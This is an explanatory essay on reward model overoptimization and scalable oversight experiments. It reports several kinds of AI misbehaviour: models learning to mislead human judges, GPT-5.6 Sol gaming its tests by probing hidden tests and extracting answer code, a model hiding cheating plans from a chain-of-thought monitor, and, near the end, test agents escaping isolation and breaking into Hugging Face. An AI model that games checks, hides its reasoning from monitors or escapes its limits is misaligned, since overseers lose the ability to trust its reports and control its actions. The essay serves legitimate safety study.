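An AI developer's own training process produces the system that exploits the grader, whereas Google doesn't create the spammers who attack its rankings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the developer trains the grader, called the reward model, on these comparisons. Further training then makes another model, called the policy, more likely to give answers that score well. If an answer scores well only because of an error in the reward model, training makes similar answers more likely too. This can happen without anyone intending it or the policy detecting the error.

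Developers also control how hard the policy optimizes, whereas Google can't make spammers try less hard. Developers can stop training at any point or go back to an earlier version of the policy. But to use this control well, they need to know when training has stopped improving the answers and started teaching the policy to exploit the grader.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that point lies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as a substitute for true quality. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the results to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as graders. They then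 optimized other models' answers against these graders and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

They optimized against the grader in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the grader picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. The researchers measured how far each method moved the policy using the KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over answers drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under that policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a distance of about 2.4.

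If the starting model's gold score is set to zero, the gold score R after optimization is roughly

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α mostly determines the early gains, and β the later losses. Both depend on the grader and the method.

For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the peak is at d = 5 with a score of 2.5. At d = 10 the gold score is back to zero, so the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. If a better grader halves β to 0.05, the peak moves to d = 10 and the score there is 5. (These values make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic for best-of-n, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers.)

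Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point. The score in its formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so a better grader can make an even bigger difference. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20 and raises the peak score from 1.4 to 5.0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to results they had already seen.

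In Yudkowsky's bell-curve example, a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality, even if the gain is small. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that this kind of random noise can't explain why the gold score rises and then falls. They mostly blame the fall on answers unlike any the grader was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the grader may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

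### Larger graders and larger policies

Larger graders had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough for the researchers to predict the peak score for graders of different sizes. Training on more comparisons also helped, although graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. But developers can't always use a larger grader. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that graders usually start out as extensively trained language models. A developer working on the largest existing model has no larger one to turn into a grader.

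The results for policy size are more favorable to the optimistic argument. If more capable systems exploit graders more, a larger policy's gold score should peak sooner, or the gap between the grader's score and the gold score should end up wider. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gaps. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but its answers were better to begin with. In one version the grader had only 12 million parameters, so the policies were 100 and 500 times its size, and the difference in policy size still hardly mattered.

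This weakens the simplest form of the objection from stronger AI, that a system exploits its grader more just because it is larger. But the researchers compared only two sizes, and they thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately. They warned that their formulas might break down once models could. They also compared the policies at equal distances, whereas a developer might train a more capable model for longer and so move it further.

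Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality. Developers can't avoid overoptimization by leaving out the reward model. In that study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so the crudest exploitation may become less common as models grow.

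### Misleading human graders

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as always right, but in practice people supply the judgments, and they can be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on a stand-in for human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

In one task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built for this task and the other from people's general preferences between chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. This reward was meant to imitate human checkers, who the researchers had noticed usually wrote a few simple tests of their own. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming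 students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had 3 minutes for each answer, and the students had 10 minutes.

| Task | All judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
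| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. In the first row, people did worse than chance after training. Laziness doesn't explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

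The trained models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed them all. When the researchers instead trained a model on whether its answers were correct, it improved at the task and misled people much less often, so the flaws in the reward probably caused the problem.

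These models had only 7 billion parameters, and the people judging them were probably better readers and programmers. But the judges had only 3 minutes, which isn't enough to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words. As with web spam, the less skilled side could still get its work accepted because the other side could spend so little effort on each item.

### The dispute over the experiment

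Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering task. The reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they ran the original setup themselves, the trained policy chose the same option almost every time.

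They then rebuilt the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the policy no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the text that had been missing originally, the policy learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the model used as well as on the missing text.

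The critics reran only this setup and did not repeat the study with human judges. They found a milder flaw in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but doubted that this explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong. They said popular training software often cuts text short and that they had withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents.

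The critics are right that in ordinary training, a developer who has the passage should give it to the grader, and the original paper didn't mention that the grader lacked it. But the reply describes a situation that would become more common if AI systems became more capable than their overseers, because a grader that can't follow an answer can't judge it any better than one that never received the passage. In the original experiment, the grader couldn't tell whether an answer was right or only sounded right, so the policy could earn more reward only by sounding right. Giving the grader the passage in the repaired experiment let the policy earn more by answering correctly.

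### A model that cheated on its tests

For programming tasks, the grader can be a set of tests run on the code instead of a reward model or a person, but a model can look for ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the most capable models do it too.

In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that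 described the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

- About 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.
- About 71 hours if METR leaves them out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.
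- More than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR also thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of other test results OpenAI shared. An evaluator who trusted the automatic scores would have overestimated the model's time horizon more than twentyfold.

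METR doesn't say why the model cheated so often, but notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. Training on automatically scored tasks would encourage cheating if the scoring program missed some of it, but the test results alone can't confirm that this was the cause. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

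METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so easy to see, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably be visible too. It said it would worry more if a future model showed much less misconduct, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Google's spam counts were similarly ambiguous.

### Retraining the grader

Search engines kept up with spammers by revising their rankings, and developers can likewise improve a grader. One way is to collect more comparisons before training starts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that this helps slowly. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

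√(min(log M, K)).

They tested the part of the formula involving M, the number of comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller graders and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, but for the smallest grader a plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that the gains flatten out. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only 40%. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion comparisons.

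But the theory assumes the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing how good they are. Google does nearly the opposite when it studies the spam that got through and adjusts its filters. A developer can do something similar by pausing training, asking people to compare the policy's latest answers, and training a new grader on those comparisons.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. If the developer trains k graders in turn and each covers an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score is

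R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, training against a single grader gives a score of about −1.5, so the policy ends up worse than it started. Training against four graders gives about 5.4. Each doubling of the number of graders, k, adds the same amount, so the benefit of each extra grader shrinks. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same for every grader, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of graders.

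In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy over four rounds, with a new grader in each. The gap between the grader's scores and the gold scores narrowed every round, but the gains levelled off after about three, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each grader on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that had already overoptimized didn't recover when training continued with a new grader. A developer can avoid this by going back to an earlier version, but first has to notice the overoptimization.

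The correction loop worked here, but the new comparisons always came from a gold model with 7 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the policy. Fatigue and time limits didn't affect its judgments, which were correct by definition. The experiment therefore shows how well retraining works when a reliable judge supplies the labels.

Retraining can fail badly when the judges are wrong more often than right. Suppose a developer had asked Wen's readers to label new data for the task-specific reward model. Before training, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers, so most of their labels for those answers would have been correct, and a grader trained on enough of them could learn to reject wrong answers. After training, they accepted 65%, so most of the labels would be mistaken, and collecting more would only make the new grader more confident in the mistake. These percentages come from the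 disputed experiment, but the same thing would happen wherever judges accept most of the wrong answers of some kind.

Aouad and colleagues found a similar trend when they added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels. The better answer in each pair always had more than an even chance of winning, so the errors tended to cancel out. But when a policy exploits a weakness in its judges, their errors all favor the same kind of answer and don't cancel out.

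If a developer penalizes only the cheating that its reviewers catch, training still rewards the cheating they miss, and the model may learn to cheat in ways that are harder to see. New training data can also be less independent of the model than it seems. Maier, Maier and David note in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that a model in use can change the environment that later training data comes from. For example, people who have grown used to a model's style of argument may find it more convincing when they label its answers.

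A developer who can't trust new labels can still train the policy less. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the allowed KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need to limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI. Gao and colleagues predicted where the gold score would peak, but they did so by fitting curves to the gold model's scores. A developer without a reliable judge can't check whether they stopped training early enough.

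## Experiments in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one

A judge can be less capable than the system it judges if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Research on scalable oversight, which studies how weaker judges can reliably supervise stronger systems, depends heavily on this difference. Researchers disagree about how often checking is easier. They have tested weaker overseers in games, quizzes and programming tasks where the experimenters already know the right answer.

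### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that checking work is generally easier than doing it. His examples include football fans, who can tell who is winning without being able to play well, shoppers, who can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers, who can judge work in much less time than it takes to do. Most computer scientists believe that many mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Leike's most detailed example is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet the committees made the same decision on 77% of them.

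Committees often agree by chance, which makes that figure less impressive. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. A polished but mistaken paper could also persuade both committees.

Leike himself lists several exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in them, and poor products often flood the market. A deliberately hidden flaw may be much harder to find than an honest mistake. If reviewers suspect that a program contains an attack, they can't safely run it to test it, so they may find it easier to rewrite it from scratch. The last two exceptions matter most for an AI system its developers don't trust.

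John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks checking work is often hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, to how hard checking is. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate work to AI systems and keep only what passes. As evidence that it isn't, Wentworth points to household goods, which can be bad in ways buyers don't notice. Christiano answers that he claims only that checking work is easier than doing it. A buyer may miss a flaw in a refrigerator, but would find it even harder to build a better one.

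Software shows more clearly where they differ. Anyone can see whether a website works, but a reviewer checking that it is secure has to rule out every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one. Christiano accepts that security holes are hard to find, but argues that they are easy to confirm once pointed out, and that other AI systems can point them out. This would help a weak judge a great deal, but only if the critic can find the flaw and will report it. If the critic reports nothing, the judge can't tell whether the program is safe or the critic missed something.

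### Informed oversight

Christiano also described the informed oversight problem: a judge may need to know what the judged system knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that this can be difficult even if the judge is smarter than the system. Suppose a model is asked to write an original story but copies one from an obscure book. The model may know where the story came from, even though a judge who has read far more books has never seen that one.

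In the article's notation, U(y) is the true value of an output y, and B(y) is the judge's score for it. Training pushes the system to maximize B(y). This is harmless if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to the system, which roughly means that the system can't predict the judge's mistakes. Such a system does best by doing good work. But suppose a system can write its own story, with a true value of 7, or copy one, with a true value of 2. If it knows the judge would score them 7 and 9, it can get a higher score by copying.

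One possible solution is to show the judge how the system reached its output, so that the judge has the same information as the system. Developers do this to some extent when their monitors read a model's chain of thought. The LessWrong version of *Informed oversight* notes a drawback, which is that the judge must then understand something about how the system thinks.

These arguments don't settle how large a capability gap a judge can cope with. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody really knew how well the proposed scalable oversight methods worked, and that he wanted to build prototypes to find out.

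### Four games between a Guard and a Houdini

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard":

- Mafia. Five villagers (the Guards) play against one secret Mafia member (the Houdini), who removes a player each night. By day, everyone still in the game talks and then votes on whom to eliminate.
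- Debate. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks the winner. The judge doesn't see the source material.
- Backdoor Code. The Houdini alters a correct program so that it fails on one secret input but still passes its original tests. The Guard inspects the code five times and decides by majority whether it contains a backdoor.
- Wargames. In a role-play about a fictional AI company, the Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates five months of events and then decides whether the AI escaped.

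The researchers used up to 14 models and paired each with every other. They converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale of skill that comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1 in 101. Each model received two ratings for each game, because a model good at catching a Houdini may be bad at playing one. The researchers chose the ratings whose predicted win rates best matched the observed ones.

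They also measured general capability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. These ratings are a rough measure, since people may vote for an answer because they like its style.

The researchers expected the link between general capability and skill at a game to have three stages. At first, extra capability makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above some threshold, extra capability brings extra skill. Eventually there is nothing left to gain, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. The researchers modelled this as a sloping line between two plateaus. If the slope is 0.5, a model on that part of the line that gains 200 points of general capability gains 100 points of skill at the game.

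To test this shape, they had models write programs for a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then answering each move of k with 5 − k, which brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The ratings showed a low plateau, a rise, and a high plateau once models had found the winning strategy. Not every oversight game showed both plateaus, so they dropped a plateau wherever it didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

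### Chains of trusted models

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, which splits a large capability gap into smaller steps. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next one. TrustRank similarly extended an inspector's judgments from vetted sites to the pages those sites linked to.

Every step has to succeed, so a longer chain is more likely to fail. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

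Multiplying the rates assumes that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. That may not be true in practice, for instance if models from one developer share a blind spot. If five steps each fail 10% of the time, the chain fails 10% of the time when all the failures coincide and 50% of the time when they never do, so the calculation could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. An error in the 90% success rate assumed for each step is probably more dangerous. The researchers instructed their Guards to catch the Houdini, but a model that has only just become trusted may not try as hard.

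Whether more steps help depends on who tends to win when both sides are equally capable. Suppose a point of general capability is worth one point of skill in either role, and the Guard has a head start of h points. If n equal steps cover a total gap of Δ points, the chain succeeds with probability

[1 + 10^((Δ/n − h)/400)]^(−n).

With no head start for the overseer and a gap of 400, one step of oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps succeed 5.8%. With a head start of 800 and a gap of 800, one step succeeds 50% of the time and five steps succeed 88%. Nested oversight therefore raises the success rate when the game favors the overseer and lowers it when the game favors neither side.

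The table shows Engels and colleagues' estimates for a gap of 400 points in general capability. These estimates assume the best number of steps for each game, so they are not results for a single check.

| Game | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
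| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while players who act at random in the other games almost never win. The estimate for debate is 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, so a developer could hardly rely on such a judge.

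More capable debaters were no better at beating the judge, presumably because extra skill helps the debater who is telling the truth as much as the one who isn't. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, though on the fourth, greater capability made little difference to either debaters or judges. This gives a developer who can improve the judge some reason to prefer such a game. But the debaters in this experiment always argued against each other, and the researchers acknowledge that more advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

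The Wargames results show that a favorable trend isn't enough. Guards improved while Houdinis hardly did, yet the estimated success rate was the lowest of the four games. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should also favor the overseer from the start. TrustRank gave search engines this kind of initial advantage.

Backdoor Code had the opposite trend, but this is weak evidence about deception. More capable Houdinis won more often because their altered programs worked more often. The Guard was just as likely to notice a working backdoor whether a strong or a weak model had written it. The backdoors were also often obvious to people.

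### Debate when the judge lacks expertise

The theory behind debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the evidence for it comes from tests in which the debaters could read a text and the judge couldn't. A debater can give the judge the missing information by quoting the text. It is harder to help a judge who can see everything but doesn't understand the subject.

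To test the harder case, the researchers used pairs of strong models as consultants on expert-level questions, many of them from graduate science. They kept only the 620 questions on which the two consultants disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two much weaker models. In the debates, each consultant had to defend its first answer. The researchers compared debate with a method they call disagreement resolution, in which the consultants look for the exact point on which they differ and may change their answers.

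| Method | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after separate arguments from both consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better consultant, without a judge | 64.6% |

A judge choosing between the consultants by coin toss would have been right 50% of the time, so on average these judges learned nothing useful from the debates about which consultant to believe. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but always siding with the better consultant would have done even better.

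The judge also contributed little to the new method. The consultants agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both consultants settled on a wrong answer, the judge almost never rejected it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally reason honestly, and say that both methods are vulnerable if they don't. So disagreement resolution may be a good way to get better answers from models that developers already trust, but it provides little evidence of whether a model is trustworthy.

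Debate did somewhat better with more capable judges. In a comparison that used one of the two pairs of consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges and trailed it by about 3 points with stronger ones. Engels and colleagues also found that a judge's skill matters in debate. This is a problem because debate is supposed to help overseers who are much less capable than the AI they oversee.

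### Judges who expect the model to be right

People who oversee a capable model will usually know that it is right most of the time, and this can bias them towards accepting its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with people who lacked expert knowledge of the questions. In one study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

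Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong but did not help overall. An example with invented figures shows how both can be true. Someone who always defers to the model is right 75% of the time. If a new procedure leads people to catch 40% of the model's mistakes but also to reject 15% of its correct answers, they are right 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 73.75% of the time, slightly less often than if they had deferred. If the model's accuracy rises to 95% and nothing else changes, they are right about 83% of the time, 12 points below what deferring would achieve. A developer who worries about rare, serious mistakes may still want the procedure.

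In another study, people researched the model's answers online, and one group also received guidance from the model on how to check them. The research made both groups more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong, so the extra effort made these overseers harder to correct.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that some of the success came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

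### Training on a weaker model's labels

A stronger model trained on a judge's labels doesn't necessarily copy the judge's mistakes, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident when it disagreed with a label, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was much better than the weaker model, though not as good as GPT-4 can do with correct labels. Researchers have since tested the effect in models that process images and studied theoretically when it should occur.

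This can work when the labels contain scattered errors. If a weak teacher mislabels one sum in five at random, ordinary arithmetic still fits the labels better than any other simple rule. But if the teacher always accepts confident answers, the rule "sound confident" fits the labels perfectly, and a capable student can learn that instead. As with retrained reward models, more labels help only if the judge's errors cancel out, but the biases that Recchia and colleagues studied all favor the model.

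Engels and colleagues suggest treating this kind of training as another oversight game and measuring its ratings too, but they leave that for later work.

### Keeping failures at a chosen rate

A developer can also accept that overseers will miss things and make the system more cautious when they do. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method for this. A strong agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. Weaker overseers then score the same actions, together with a safe default such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the default's, the larger its penalty. The method picks the action with the highest value of

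usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, someone determines whether it did harm. If α is the share of harmful actions the developer is willing to accept, λ changes by

η × (1 − α) after a harmful action, and by −η × α after a harmless one,

where η is a fixed step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful action, so over a long run about one action in 20 does harm. The researchers prove that the rate can't stay above the target, provided the default is always safe and the overseers give every other action a different score from the default.

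The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each problem, putting a different amount of work into each one. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. The quickest solution was the safe default. Ten overseers, all copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution. Each overseer saw only four random files from the rest of the project.

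With a target of 5%, the system chose a flawed solution in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the quickest solution solved 12.0%. Always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of those solutions contained the flaw.

Much of this result comes from the rule for changing λ, and little from the overseers' skill. A developer could ignore the overseers and choose the most thorough solution in a random 1 in 11 cases and the quickest one in the rest. This would also let through 5% flawed solutions and solve about 13.5% of the problems. Using the overseers raised the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point, or two or three problems in 300. The method did adapt well when conditions changed. In a separate test, the researchers raised the share of sabotaged solutions from 20% to 80% partway through, and the failure rate stayed within about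 2 percentage points of the target.

The rule resembles the correction loop in web search, since it responds to harm that someone has noticed. The researchers knew which solutions they had sabotaged, so the system always received feedback on its mistakes. A developer with weak overseers wouldn't always find out about mistakes, which the researchers list as a limitation. They also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over many actions.

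In an earlier paper, *The Oversight Game* (2025), the same two researchers studied an agent that decides when to ask for help. In a simple grid world, the human overseer didn't know the agent's goal and could only pick a random move that avoided lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to step in there, and together they avoided every accident. This shows that even a weak overseer can correct a cooperative agent. But the human in this game can intervene only when asked, so an agent that wants to avoid correction can stay silent.

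### From these games to superhuman systems

The models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from a small Llama model to the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. A gap of 400 points is almost one and a half times that range, so all four success rates come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers also assumed that neither the Guard's nor the Houdini's skill would level off. Oversight will do worse than estimated if the Guard's skill levels off first, which seems likely when the Guard is a person, and better if the Houdini's does.

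The Houdinis in these games were also following instructions to deceive. A superhuman system with its own goals might find strategies that no instruction would produce, or lose on purpose while researchers are testing it. The researchers needed to know the right answer to score any of these experiments, so they couldn't include the cases that matter most after the reversal, in which no person can tell whether the overseer was right.

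Leike calls oversight of today's models "easy mode". He says that people who fail at it shouldn't expect to succeed with harder cases, and that even success now doesn't rule out failure later. By that standard, the poor results for debate with weak judges count for more than the success of the calibrated system. Leike wants people to oversee a system just good enough to speed up alignment research, rather than a vastly superior one, and to use its work to prepare for the next. The first system would then be closer in ability to its overseers, but this is still a form of nested oversight, and Leike warns that the research would need intense scrutiny because it would shape later systems.

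A chain of this kind would have to be far more reliable than anything in these experiments. For a five-step chain to fail at most once in 1,000 attempts, each step could fail at most about once in 5,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, researchers would need about 15,000 trials of each step without a failure. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games of Wargames for each pair of models.

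## Monitoring at OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in, 2025 to 2026

In most of the experiments with weaker overseers, the judge saw only a finished answer or argument. Developers can often see more, because many current models write a chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this chain of thought may detect a plan to cheat even if it could not have detected the cheating in the result. Google has no equivalent for spammers, because it sees their pages and links but not their plans.

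### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

Developers can give this job to a trusted model, which is one they are confident isn't working against them. Trusted models are usually weaker, but a weaker model can often do the job because understanding a plan takes less skill than thinking of one. For example, if the model in the informed oversight problem had first written that it could copy its story from an old book, the judge could have objected without knowing the book.

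Reading a model's reasoning only helps if the model needs to write it down, writes it clearly and includes the incriminating part. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) split the problem into two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A correct proof in private shorthand has good coverage but poor legibility, while a clear paragraph that skips the decisive step is legible but has poor coverage.

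The Google DeepMind researchers had a language model score chains of thought on both measures. They checked the scoring on reasoning they had deliberately made worse, then applied it to several leading models, which scored highly. They say the method complements tests in which a model tries to evade its monitors, because the method measures only how models reason by default.

A few months earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations had called this kind of monitoring "new and fragile" in the subtitle of a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Emmons and colleagues say that changes in how developers train models or in the models' architecture could end such monitoring.

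Training can teach a model to hide its plans to cheat if the developer penalizes the plans a monitor finds in its reasoning. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task earns the model 0.4 points on average, and cheating earns 1. The developer then subtracts 1 point whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. Cheating openly now earns 0, less than an honest attempt, but cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning still earns 1. If the model ever does that, training will reinforce it, and the developer will see less cheating in the reasoning while the cheating continues.

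This is Goodhart's law again, with the chain of thought as the proxy. The developer can avoid the problem by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward and using it only to find and fix tasks that allow cheating. But then a model that openly plans to cheat goes unpunished, and fixing every such task takes a lot of work.

### Who noticed the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It turned off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the most the models could do. It meant to keep the agents, which are copies of a model working with software tools, isolated from the internet and from one another. But the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its production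 systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The dates in the table come from that report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
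| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After a shared server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it | Took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July |
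| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests within six hours |
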